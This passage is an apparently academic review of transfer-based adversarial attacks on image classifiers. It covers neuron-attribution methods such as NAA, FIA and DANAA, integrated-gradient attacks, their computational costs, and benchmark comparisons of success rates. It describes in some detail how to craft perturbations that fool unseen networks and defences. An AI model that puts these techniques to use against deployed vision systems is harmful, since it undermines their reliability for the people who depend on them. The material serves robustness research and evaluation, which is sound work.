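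3. Run the original photograph and a black image through the network and record both sets of activations.
4. Take ten MI-FGSM steps from the original photograph that lower the sum of all the simplified attributions in the layer. The averaged gradients and the black image's activations stay fixed, while the activations of the altered image change from step to step.

### Whether the two factors are independent

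Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption that G and R are uncorrelated by noting that G comes from the later layers and R from the earlier ones. But both vary along the same path, so they can be correlated even though the layers have separate weights.

The assumption is exactly true when a neuron's activation grows in proportion to the brightness of the picture, because R is then constant and cannot vary with anything else. The opening example meets this condition if y rises steadily from 0 to 4, and the simplified score of 4 × 1/4 = 1 is then correct.

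Now suppose the neuron stays at 0 until the picture reaches half its brightness, then climbs steadily to 4. R is 0 for the first half of the path and 8 for the second. The output still saturates at y = 1, which the neuron now reaches five-eighths of the way along, so G is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards. The simplified score is 4 × 5/8 = 2.5, although the neuron still contributes only 1. The score is too high because the average includes the gradient from the first half of the path, where the neuron was inactive. Networks that replace negative sums with zero often have thresholds like this, so such errors are likely, though Zhang and colleagues do not report how large they are in a real classifier.

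They see the assumption as an advantage for transfer. An attribution that keeps the relation between G and R ties the adversarial example to the surrogate's particular combination of early and late layers. Dropping the relation should loosen that tie, which would help against a target that shares the surrogate's early layers but has different later ones. As partial support, they cite transfer from Inception v3 to its successor, Inception v4. But there NAA succeeded on 85.0% of images and FIA on 83.2%, NAA's smallest lead over FIA on any target with that surrogate. A comparison with FIA also cannot isolate the effect of the assumption, because FIA does not use the exact attribution either.

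Completeness gives a better argument that the attributions must be somewhat inexact. The exact attributions of a layer add up to F(x) − F(b), and the black image's score F(b) is constant. An attacker who recomputed the exact attributions at every step and lowered their sum would therefore just be lowering F, as in an ordinary attack on the output. NAA differs from such an attack only because it drops the covariance and keeps the gradients fixed.

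Since the black image's activations are constant, subtracting them does not change the gradient that the attack follows. NAA therefore lowers a sum of activations with fixed weights, exactly as FIA does, and its weights are also averaged gradients. The main difference is that NAA averages gradients over dimmed copies of the image, whereas FIA uses masked copies. Zhang and colleagues also follow SmoothGrad, an earlier method that averages gradients over copies with added noise, so dimming may not be the only change.

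### NAA against FIA

Zhang and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16. A year later, in *DANAA*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reran both as baselines for their own attack. The table gives success rates in per cent with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The ensemble-trained network is a version of Inception v3 trained partly on adversarial examples from several other networks.

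| Target | FIA (Zhang) | NAA (Zhang) | FIA (Jin) | NAA (Jin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-152 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3 | 36.1 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 49.5 |
| Average of three ordinary networks | 78.0 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Average of five adversarially trained networks | 39.4 | 51.4 | 43.8 | 49.4 |

NAA beat FIA in both comparisons, by a little over 3 points on ordinary networks. On adversarially trained networks, it led by 12.0 points in the first comparison and 5.6 in the second. NAA's own results were nearly the same in both, so most of the difference comes from FIA's results. The masking rate may be one reason, since FIA works best with a lower rate against adversarially trained networks than against ordinary ones.

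The gain was also larger on adversarially trained targets (7 to 13 points) than on ordinary ones (2 to 4 points) for the other three surrogates that Zhang and colleagues tried. Saturation does not obviously explain this pattern. Perhaps fading a picture evenly preserves the outlines of objects better than deleting pixels does, and adversarially trained networks seem to depend more on outlines.

### Evidence for and against the class

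Some neurons have negative attributions, which means that they lower the score of the correct class. NAA suppresses the positive ones and strengthens the negative ones. To find out which matter more, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the negative part of the objective by a factor γ:

(sum of positive attributions) − γ · (sum of the sizes of negative attributions)

Transfer from Inception v3 improved as γ rose to 1 and declined beyond that, so a unit of evidence against the class is as useful to the attacker as a unit of evidence for it.

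The NAA experiments also tested whether large attributions should get extra weight. Squaring or exponentiating each attribution emphasizes the large ones, while taking square roots or logarithms emphasizes the small ones. Of all the combinations tested for positive and negative attributions, leaving both unchanged worked best. NAA's main results accordingly use γ = 1 and no transformation.

This is relevant to attacks on Grad-CAM maps, because these attacks favour removing evidence for the correct class over adding evidence against it. The best value of γ is not evidence that this preference helps, though the test used only one surrogate. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, BFA beat FIA on all 13 models and defences. They attribute its lead to its different treatment of the two kinds of evidence, but BFA also computes its weights differently.

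### DANAA's path through noise

Jin and colleagues keep NAA's objective and its zero-covariance assumption but replace the straight path. Their Double Adversarial Neuron Attribution Attack (DANAA) starts from the photograph and moves it repeatedly:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + r · sign(∇ₓF(xₜ)) + noise )

DANAA computes the gradients for the weights from the images along this path. The path is curved instead of straight, which is meant to collect gradients where an attack would take the image. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, DANAA succeeded on an average of 84.0% of images against the three ordinary networks and 55.6% against the five adversarially trained ones. These averages were 4.5 and 6.2 percentage points higher than NAA's in the same test.

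The settings suggest that it works for a different reason. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a hundred times the step size r of 0.0025, so the path is mostly a random walk, which clipping keeps within the perturbation budget. When Jin and colleagues tried larger steps of 0.025 and 0.25, which would make the path more adversarial, transfer was worse on nearly every target. An even smaller step also did worse, so the adversarial direction may contribute something, but the comparison doesn't include a version with noise alone.

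DANAA also no longer corrects for saturation. If the score stops responding to a neuron above 1 and the neuron's value is 4, slightly noisy versions of the photograph will leave that value well above 1, and the averaged gradient will be 0. The attributions no longer add up to the whole score either, because no image on the path has a score near zero. DANAA still transfers better than NAA, so correcting for saturation cannot be essential to good transfer.

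### Integrated gradients in the pixels

An attacker can also skip the hidden layers and use the pixel attributions directly. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* does this in a method called TAIG. Each step moves every pixel against the sign of its attribution for the correct class:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(IG(xₜ))

TAIG-S uses the straight path from a black image. TAIG-R divides the path into 30 segments and shifts each turning point by random noise as large as the perturbation budget.

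With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of about 13 grey levels, TAIG-S succeeded on an average of 52.1% of images against five other convolutional networks, and TAIG-R on 79.8%. Doubling the budget raised the rates to 77.2% and 96.9%. The paper attributes TAIG-R's higher rates to smoothing: it averages gradients over images that are noisy as well as dimmed, so the result depends less on irregularities of the surrogate.

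As in NAA, the attack uses little of the attribution. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is never negative, so multiplying by it does not affect the sign, and TAIG-S follows the average gradient over dimmed copies. An older attack, the scale-invariant method, does nearly the same without any theory of attribution. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the scale-invariant method and MIG, which adds momentum to integrated gradients, both averaged 47.9% and differed by at most 1.2 points on any of the 13 models.

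Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, show how a correct explanation can make an attack change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and brightening it lowers the beagle's score, with a gradient of −0.05. With a black baseline, its attribution is 120 × (−0.05) = −6, so the attack brightens it and lowers the score. With a baseline value of 200, the attribution is (120 − 200) × (−0.05) = 4. This is correct as an explanation, because the pixel raises the beagle's score by being darker than the baseline. But an attack that relies on the sign darkens the pixel, which raises the score.

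In Ren and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, MIG with a black baseline had an average success rate of 50.8% against 12 other models and defences. Averaging over six arbitrary baselines reduced this to 13.6%, and the attack then fooled even the surrogate on only 18.6% of images.

Their own attack, MuMoDIG, uses several baselines that are never brighter than the image. It makes each one by sorting the pixel values in each colour channel, dividing them at random into groups and replacing every value with the lowest in its group. With six such baselines, the average rose to 56.4%. Adding paths from resized and otherwise distorted copies of the image raised it to 61.6%, and then discarding the paths on which some pixels would have to darken raised it to 73.9%. SIA, the best competing attack in that comparison, distorts different parts of the image in different ways and reached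 67.2%.

TAIG-R fits this account less well. Its random shifts are often larger than the steady brightening between two turning points, so many pixels darken on some segments, yet it transfers far better than the straight path. Reversals may harm transfer less when they are brief and random than when they result from the baseline and last the entire path.

### Faithful to which network

A faithful attribution describes only the surrogate. If the surrogate relied on the grain of a beagle's fur, the attribution would give that feature full weight, as FIA's averaged gradient would, even if no other network had learned to use it. Better attribution corrects errors about the surrogate, but it can still favor features that only the surrogate uses.

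Disrupting a neuron that is saturated in the surrogate can still help in some cases, because the neuron may not be saturated in the target. In the opening example, lowering y from 4 to 3 has no effect on the surrogate, but it would reduce the output of a target whose output keeps rising up to y = 5. NAA gives the neuron some weight, while FIA may give it none.

The results so far do not separate this benefit from the benefit of averaging over more varied images. Transfer improved when Zhang and colleagues used more points on the path, but using more points also means there are more image copies to average. None of the papers on these attacks checked how well its weights predict the effect of removing a neuron from the surrogate or the target.

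A direct test would change only the weights, keeping the same layer and dimmed copies. Dividing a neuron's exact attribution by its total change in activation gives the weight that NAA would use without the zero-covariance assumption. For the neuron that switches on halfway along the path, this weight is 1/4 instead of 5/8. Shrikumar's form of the attribution makes such weights practical to compute because it doesn't need a separate gradient for each neuron. If attacks using the exact weights transferred better, the improvement would be due to faithfulness. Worse transfer would support the claim that the assumption reduces overfitting.

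## What the attacks cost to compute

A ten-step momentum attack needs ten gradient computations per image. FIA and NAA take the same ten steps but first compute 30 gradients to weight the features, for a total of 40. FMAA recomputes the weights before every step, so it needs 300 gradients for the weights and ten for the steps.

These totals are somewhat too high, because many of the passes don't have to cross the whole network. To weight the features, FIA runs each copy forward to the logits but passes the gradient back only as far as the chosen layer. Its ten steps don't involve the later layers at all. Suppose the layers up to the chosen one account for a share p of the network's arithmetic, and a backward pass costs as much as a forward pass. A weighting pass then costs 1 − p/2 gradient computations and an attack step costs p, so N copies and T steps cost

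N(1 − p/2) + Tp

For FIA this comes to 30 − 5p, which is between 25 and 30 for any choice of layer. The last column below assumes a layer a quarter of the way through the network.

| Attack | Gradients for weights | Gradients for steps | Total | Total if passes stop at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| NRDM | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| FIA, NAA | 30 | 10 | 40 | 29 |
| RPA | 60 | 10 | 70 | 55 |
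| Block shuffle and rotation | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| FMAA | 300 | 10 | 310 | 265 |

NAA also needs a forward pass for the black image. NRDM can take less compute than an attack on the output. Code that always computes the logits loses part of these savings.

### The price of exact attribution

Without its zero-covariance assumption, NAA would need the derivative of every neuron in the layer with respect to every pixel. Each backward pass gives the derivatives of one number, so a layer with H × W positions and C channels would need H × W × C backward passes at each point on the path from the black image. Zhang and colleagues estimate this at nearly one million gradient operations per point, and their approximation reduces it to one.

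Their figure matches the size of one of the layers they attack, Conv2d_4a_3x3 in Inception-ResNet-v2. For a 299 × 299 pixel image, this layer has 71 × 71 positions and 192 channels, or 967,872 neurons. With one backward pass per neuron at each of thirty points, a single image would take 29 million passes. The layer they use in Inception v3, Mixed_5b, has 35 × 35 × 256 = 313,600 neurons and would take 9.4 million.

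*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that MI-FGSM on Inception v3 took 23.39 seconds for 1,000 images. That is about 430 gradient computations per second, so 9.4 million would take roughly six hours. The actual time would be shorter, since these passes go through only the layers before Mixed_5b, but it would still be far too long for a test on 1,000 images.

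However, Shrikumar and colleagues' form of the attribution avoids these passes. The forward passes at the 30 points already produce the activations it needs, so nearly exact attributions would take about the same 30 gradient computations. Saving time is therefore a weak reason to assume zero covariance, and the assumption has to be justified by its supposed benefit to transfer.

### When attention maps need second derivatives

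In a Grad-CAM map, the weight α_k of each channel A_k is itself an average gradient. To attack the map, one has to differentiate both α_k and A_k with respect to the pixels. Wherever the map is positive, its derivative is

Σ_k ( α_k · ∂A_k/∂x + A_k · ∂α_k/∂x )

The first term needs only ordinary gradients. The second term contains the derivative of a gradient, so it needs second derivatives of the logit. Software can compute it by running a backward pass through the backward pass, without building the full table of second derivatives. This typically takes a few times as much computation as a plain gradient, and more memory.

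The second term is zero in many convolutional networks. A trained VGG network or ResNet consists of weighted sums, averages, maximums and steps that replace negative values with zero, so the logit is piecewise linear and α_k stays constant until some neuron switches on or off. An attacker who treats α_k as a fixed number gets the same gradient with less computation. The second derivatives matter if the map starts from a probability instead of a logit, because the softmax function is curved. They also matter in a vision transformer, where self-attention makes the logit itself curved. FIA and NAA don't need them on any network, because their weights are held fixed during each step.

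### What more gradients buy

FIA's gains level off as more masked copies are added, and Wang, Guo and colleagues settled on 30. Zhang and colleagues also chose 30 points for NAA's path, as a compromise between transfer and computation. One would expect this levelling-off from averaging. If the copies' errors are independent, going from 5 to 30 copies cuts the random error by 59% for 25 more gradients, but cutting it by another 59% takes 180 copies, or 150 more gradients. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the copies share.

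FIA computes four times as many gradients as momentum, but this probably isn't the only reason it performs better, because running a plain attack for more steps barely changes its success rate. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) ran a plain iterated attack on ResNet-50 for 10, 20 and 40 steps. Averaged over ten targets, it succeeded on 13.4%, 14.1% and 13.7% of images. A stricter control for FIA would be to average the output loss over masked copies of each image.

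When an attack adds little computation, it is easy to include a control that uses equal compute. The attack in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) computes one gradient on the clean image to decide where the perturbation should go. To rule out this extra gradient as the cause of the attack's higher success rate, the paper includes a control that counts the gradient toward a total of 50 (49 + 1), and the gain remained. The paper also acknowledges that the attack needs substantially more forward passes than some competing attacks, so counting only backward passes would understate its relative computation.

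### Measured seconds and memory

Weng and colleagues timed eleven attacks on a model's output and, separately, three attacks on its features. The gradient counts in the table assume each attack's usual settings, and the times are for 1,000 images with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The scale-invariant attack averages over five dimmed copies of the image at each step, variance tuning samples 20 nearby images, and the spectrum attack alters the frequencies of 20 copies.

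| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Seconds | Seconds predicted from MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 23 | 23 |
| Scale-invariant | 50 | 110 | 117 |
| Variance tuning | 210 | 452 | 491 |
| Spectrum | 200 | 724 | 468 |
| FDA | 10 | 1,421 | 23 |
| FIA | 40 | 7,081 | 94 |
| NAA | 40 | 7,163 | 94 |

For the scale-invariant attack and variance tuning, the gradient count predicts the time to within 10%. The spectrum attack takes longer than predicted, presumably because converting images to frequencies and back is slow. FIA, a feature attack, took 75 times as long as its gradients should need. The proportions among the three feature attacks are reasonable, since FIA and NAA took almost the same time and about five times as long as FDA. The whole group must therefore have run under different conditions, perhaps in older code or with one image at a time, and FIA's time of seven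 seconds per image reflects that set-up rather than the attack.

Weng and colleagues use these times to argue for their own method, which needs no weights. It splits a layer's feature map into simple patterns by singular value decomposition, keeps only the strongest, and passes it through the remaining layers alongside the full features. The attack then computes its loss on the two sets of logits combined. Adding this to an existing attack increases its running time by only about 25–30%, but the sevenfold advantage over FIA in their timings (1,029 seconds against 7,081) is probably mostly an artefact.

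Elapsed time also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. FIA's 30 masked copies don't depend on one another, so a graphics card with enough memory can process them together. The ten attack steps have to run in sequence. FMAA must alternate between processing masked copies and taking attack steps, but it can still process each set of 30 copies at once.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports running times for attacks using 101 altered copies of each image. Three attacks that process the copies in parallel took 1.85 to 3.08 seconds per image, and their memory use grew with the number of copies. Three others, whose published code processes the copies largely one after another, took 9.5 to 39.5 seconds per image, but their memory use stayed nearly constant.

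### Ensembles, generators and learned starting points

An attacker can also compute gradients on more surrogates. Using four networks for ten steps takes 40 gradient computations, as many as FIA. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how much computation such ensembles need. With momentum and a budget of 16, a fixed set of four networks succeeded on 72.6% of images, averaged over eight targets. Using all 20 available networks raised the average to 93.2% but took five times as much computation.

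The paper's own method, SEA, draws four of the 20 networks at random for each step. It reached 88.4% with the computation of only four networks per step, so most of the benefit of a large ensemble came from variety between steps. SEA took 5.9 minutes and 14.1 GB of memory for 1,000 images. Four methods that combine networks in more elaborate ways took between 9.1 and 92.9 minutes, and the best of them reached 80.4%.

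In the same study, gradient computations took longer on heavier networks. Attacking with four ResNets took 1.8 minutes and with four dual-path networks, a heavier design, 6.4 minutes, yet the attacks transferred about equally well (73.3% and 73.0%).

Some ensembles need training time that per-image times leave out. Zou and colleagues report that their attack NAMEA takes less than a second per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card. CSA, a competing attack, first has to train four special surrogates for about 69.6 hours each. More than half of that time is spent measuring the gap between training and validation accuracy after every pass through the data.

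Generators take this trade-off furthest, since nearly all their computation happens in training. *LFAA* (2023) trained its generator, which makes targeted examples, on 10,000 ImageNet images. Each pass through that set takes at least 10,000 gradient computations, enough for FIA to attack 250 images. One pass through the 1.28 million images used for dSVA takes at least as many as FIA would need to attack 32,000. The real break-even points are higher, because training also involves running and updating the generator and may take many passes. A generator therefore makes sense for someone who wants very many examples from the same surrogate.

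BMAT, the method of Liu, Guo and Gao, uses its extra computation to find a better starting perturbation. It runs a short attack on the surrogate while adjusting the surrogate's weights to resist, and one backward pass gives the gradients for both. It then changes the starting perturbation so that the short attack would do more harm to a second network. This outer step involves second derivatives, which BMAT approximates rather than computing in full. After a few rounds, an ordinary attack starts from the learned perturbation.

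Liu and colleagues call the extra computation moderate. In one test, BMAT added 1.96 to 2.91 seconds to a plain attack that took 6.82 seconds. In another, which processed one image at a time, a momentum attack with random resizing took 0.35 seconds and used 399 MB. The fast version of BMAT took over four times as long, at 1.49 seconds, and used 1,201 MB, but it raised the average success rate from 39.5% to 46.5%. The relative increase in time was probably smaller in the first test because of fixed overhead such as loading the model. In a third test, raising the plain attack's backward passes from 10 to 40 increased its time only from 2.68 to 3.15 seconds.

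That third test also compared the methods at 40 backward passes each. BMAT succeeded 15.0% of the time, against 8.0% for the plain attack, but it took 4.64 seconds and used more than twice as much memory.

### Equal steps or equal time

Most papers on transfer compare attacks after the same number of steps, usually ten. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, argue that this is the wrong constraint, because an attacker has no reason to stop every attack at the same step. An attacker without a deadline would run each attack for as long as it keeps improving, and one with a deadline would choose the attack that succeeds most often in the time available.

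In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, after 100 steps. When both ran for 30 minutes per batch, MIDI-FGSM was ahead, because it is nearly twice as fast and could take twice as many steps. With enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished sooner than Admix did with 40 steps.

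Running an attack for longer does not always help. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked at around ten steps and then fell, although the loss on the surrogates kept rising. An attacker cannot use success on the surrogates to decide when to stop, because the attacks fooled them on nearly every image almost at once, long before transfer reached its best level. Suya and colleagues leave the search for a better signal to future work.

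Their objection applies with some force to feature attacks. FIA and FMAA both count as ten-step attacks, but FIA computes 4 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM, and FMAA computes 31 times as many. Comparing attacks by step count does not always favour feature attacks, since block shuffling, also with ten steps, computes five times as many gradients as FIA. Wang, Ge and colleagues also warn that the lack of common standards can bias comparisons between transfer attacks.

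Comparing attacks at equal running time also has a weakness, because it favors faster code. Suya and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that both time and operation counts have limitations. Under the conditions in which FIA was timed, an equal-time test would have given MI-FGSM about 3,000 steps for every run of FIA, mostly because MI-FGSM's code was faster. Gradient counts carry over from one machine to another and running times don't, so a careful comparison should report both, along with the hardware and the number of images per batch.

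### Who has to care about the cost

Computation time matters little to someone who wants to fool one classifier with one picture. At 430 gradient computations per second, FIA takes a tenth of a second and FMAA less than one second. Even the slow times from Weng and colleagues amount to seven seconds. Such an attacker should use the method that transfers best, and has time to combine it with an ensemble.

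Computing time starts to matter in large robustness tests. At the same speed, running FIA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes about 80 minutes and FMAA about ten hours, for one surrogate and one choice of layer. At seven seconds per image, FIA alone would take four days. A benchmark with several surrogates and dozens of attacks takes many times longer, which is one reason researchers usually test on 1,000 images.

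Computation time is a serious problem in adversarial training, where Yang and colleagues call efficiency "even more critical". Ordinary training computes one gradient per image in each pass through the data. Generating a new adversarial example for each image raises this to 11 gradients with MI-FGSM, 41 with FIA and 311 with FMAA. At the speed above, a single pass through the 1.28 million ImageNet training images with FIA would take about 34 hours, and training usually takes dozens of passes.

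A defender can avoid most of this computation by generating the adversarial examples on other networks whose weights don't change. The examples stay valid as transfer attacks throughout training, so the defender can reuse one set in every training pass. Generating that set with FIA takes about 33 hours. The risk is that the network learns to resist those particular perturbations and little else.

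## How the attacks fare in independent comparisons

A feature attack is worth the extra computation only if it also does well in independent tests. Researchers who introduce an attack choose the surrogate, the layer and the settings for competing attacks, and they nearly always report that their own performs best. Benchmarks that run many attacks under the same conditions confirm some of these gains, but results for FIA and NAA vary widely from one benchmark to another.

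### The 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. They tested the resulting images on eight networks (ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers) and on five defences. They added momentum to attacks that change only the image or the objective, unless the attack had its own optimisation procedure.

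The published averages cover all 13 models, including the surrogate, where almost every attack succeeds. Some also don't match the individual results. FIA's 13 success rates average 41.0%, but the published figure is 38.6%. The averages below, in per cent, are calculated from the individual rates, with the surrogate kept separate. The last three attacks do not target features. MEF looks for an image whose loss stays high when its pixel values change slightly, called a flat optimum. DRA retrains the surrogate before attacking it, and OPS computes gradients under random transformations and noise.

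| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven other networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| Attention-guided Transfer Attack | 99.8 | 19.9 | 24.9 |
| FIA | 98.0 | 39.4 | 31.8 |
| NAA | 84.7 | 40.4 | 31.9 |
| DANAA | 96.8 | 57.7 | 43.0 |
| RPA | 95.1 | 65.3 | 46.2 |
| P2FA | 100.0 | 79.6 | 48.8 |
| BFA | 98.4 | 80.7 | 52.3 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 86.7 | 60.3 |
| DRA | 94.3 | 88.2 | 82.3 |
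| OPS | 99.8 | 96.5 | 82.0 |

FIA and NAA gain only 5 or 6 points over the momentum attack on the other networks, and almost nothing against the defences. BFA and P2FA more than double the momentum attack's success on other networks, but MEF, DRA and OPS do even better. The published average success rates are 38.3% for the momentum attack, 71.6% for BFA, 77.5% for MEF and 91.2% for OPS.

The Attention-guided Transfer Attack does much worse than the momentum attack. Its success rate is within two points of the plain iterated attack's on all 13 models. The most likely explanation is that it was run without momentum and the attention term added almost nothing, perhaps because its weight was too small.

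### Why FIA and NAA score so low

Part of the gap between these scores and those in the original papers comes from the choice of targets. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA only on convolutional networks. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it averaged 87% on ordinary ones, 22 points more than momentum. On the three other convolutional networks in the 2026 benchmark, FIA averages 59.1% and momentum 49.6%. This 9.5-point lead is less than half the original one, so the transformers in the benchmark explain only some of the difference.

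A second benchmark narrows down the causes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared 23 attacks, also with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. They used 5,000 pictures that four convolutional networks all classified correctly, and they let the iterated attacks run until they stopped improving. The two studies had similar targets in common, although one used VGG-19 and the other VGG-16. These are the success rates in per cent:

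| Study | Target | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | VGG-19 | 78.1 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | VGG-16 | 57.9 | 71.2 | 61.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Inception v3 | 55.8 | 88.4 | 85.0 |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | Inception v3 | 37.4 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Vision transformer | 31.4 | 61.8 | 55.0 |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | Vision transformer | 14.5 | 12.6 | 19.5 |

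Both FIA and momentum do worse in the 2026 benchmark, so something about the benchmark makes transfer harder in general. But FIA's lead over momentum on Inception v3 also shrinks from 33 points to 3, which suggests a problem specific to FIA.

The choice of layer is a plausible cause. The original FIA experiments never used ResNet-50 as a surrogate, so anyone who runs FIA on it has to pick a layer. Zhao and colleagues attacked the second of the network's four groups of residual units, and found that every feature attack whose layer they could vary did much worse on the last group. The 2026 paper gives each attack's settings only in its accompanying code. The number of steps may also matter, since ten could be too few for some attacks to converge.

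The surrogate's weights may also differ between studies. Torchvision has released new ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that these are more robust than the old ones. Two studies that both attack "ResNet-50" can therefore obtain different gradients.

Image size probably matters less. The 2026 benchmark shrinks its images from 299 to 224 pixels a side before the attack, whereas the original FIA and NAA tests resized the finished adversarial examples to suit each target. Resizing can weaken a perturbation by blending neighbouring pixels, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet networks, reports that it can reduce transfer significantly. But *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found a small effect. When each target resized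 and cropped its input in the usual way, average accuracy under a plain iterated attack rose from 86.2% to 87.8%.

### Feature attacks with a stronger optimiser

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called TA-Bench to test whether an attack still helps once the attacker uses better optimisation. They used each of ten networks, including five vision transformers or close relatives, as the surrogate against the other nine. They attacked 5,000 pictures, using 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8.

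The comparison ran each feature attack twice, first with plain iterated steps and then with the best combination found in a search over existing techniques. At every step, this combination adds noise to the image, deletes patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and then applies a form of momentum that looks one step ahead. It needs no extra gradients because it uses only one altered copy of the image per step.

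The table shows the targets' average accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The first row shows results for the optimiser on its own.

| Attack | Plain iterated steps | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| No feature objective | 91.6 | 42.4 |
| Transferable Adversarial Perturbations | 91.3 | 51.5 |
| Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack | 79.9 | 41.5 |
| FIA | 80.1 | 54.1 |
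| NAA | 72.7 | 42.6 |

With plain steps, NAA lowers accuracy by 19 points and FIA by 11.5. With the stronger optimiser, NAA's advantage disappears and FIA makes the attack weaker. The optimiser alone, which uses no feature information, lowers accuracy far more than any feature objective does with plain steps.

One explanation is that random distortions already keep the attack from overfitting the surrogate, so the averaged weights of FIA and NAA add little. Because these weights are fixed, they may also restrict the attack's direction. The results do not test this explanation directly.

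The averages also combine surrogates with different results. On Inception v3, NAA still strengthens the attack when used with the stronger optimiser, lowering accuracy from 58.6% to 54.7%. On ResNet-50, it again weakens the attack, raising accuracy from 35.7% to 38.0%. Li and colleagues tuned every attack's settings on separate images, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation here than in the 2026 benchmark.

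The intermediate-level method that Li, Guo and Chen published in 2020 is the only feature attack in the table that still improves on the stronger optimiser, and it does so by less than a point. All three also helped create TA-Bench, so the result is not fully independent.

### Weak baselines

Many reported gains come from comparing a new attack with a rival that used fewer gradients or fewer kinds of distortion. TAIG, which follows integrated gradients in the pixels, computes many gradients at each step. When Li and colleagues compared it with an ordinary attack that used the same kinds of distortion and the same number of gradients, the ordinary attack did better on average across the surrogates. They found the same for variance tuning. This supports the view that TAIG works because it averages over varied images rather than because its attributions are faithful.

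Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem among attacks that alter the image. In transfer from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded on 68.6% of pictures, while random resizing, an older method, succeeded on 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20. A paper that gave 20 copies only to variance tuning would therefore have wrongly reported an improvement.

Comparisons are not entirely fair even when all attacks have the same perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues measured the visibility of the perturbations in five ways, and nearly all 23 attacks were more visible than a plain iterated attack with the same budget. The budget limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels change by that much or whether the changes form a noticeable pattern. Some of the gain in transfer may therefore come with more visible perturbations.

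Attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries to the target have drawn the same complaints. *TransferBench* argues that earlier tests of these attacks neglected the choice of surrogates and the use of robust targets, and did not check whether the queries were needed.

### Where the rankings agree

In the benchmarks, changing a layer as much as possible was generally not enough to beat an ordinary iterated attack. In TA-Bench with plain steps, the targets were 91.6% accurate under both NRDM and the iterated attack, and 94.7% accurate under FDA. In Zhao and colleagues' study, FIA and NAA did best among five feature attacks, while one that relies on a plain distance between features did worse than an ordinary iterated attack on most targets.

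The evidence that NAA generally outperforms FIA is weaker. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FIA was slightly ahead in Zhao and colleagues' tests and in TA-Bench with plain steps, and the two were nearly level in the 2026 benchmark. In TA-Bench, FIA was also ahead on VGG-19, but NAA did better on the other eight surrogates. Its lead was 7 points on Inception v3 and 16 on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. Many of the results originally reported for NAA used Inception v3, and its advantage over FIA holds up on that model.

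BFA led FIA by 41 points in the 2026 benchmark, but this result is less certain because Yang, Liu and Ming had found that BFA did worse than FIA with the same surrogate.

Features also seem to be a good objective for generators. In the 2026 benchmark, a generator trained to disrupt features had an average success rate of 75.1% over all 13 models, compared with 69.6% for CDA, which was trained to disrupt the output. In TA-Bench, the target models kept 52.9% accuracy against GAPF, a generator trained on features, and 70.0% against CDA. Zhao and colleagues got mixed results, with GAPF doing slightly better on convolutional networks but CDA fooling a vision transformer more often (82.1% vs. 72.5%). The newer dSVA averaged only 58.5% in the 2026 benchmark, although it was the best generator against the standard vision transformer.

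These comparisons don't establish whether attacking features is better than attacking the image or the surrogate's weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that comparing across these categories can mislead because an attacker can combine methods, for example by using BFA's objective with OPS's transformations. Their benchmark doesn't test such combinations. TA-Bench suggests that the gains from combined methods will not simply add up.

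### Newer targets and smaller budgets

Wang, Zheng and colleagues reran several of the leading attacks with the 2026 benchmark's public code. They again used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but chose ConvNeXt-B and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, as targets. They counted only pictures that all the networks classified correctly before the attack. These are the average success rates on the three targets, in per cent:

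| Attack | Budget of 16 | Budget of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| P2FA | 30.2 | 5.5 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 |

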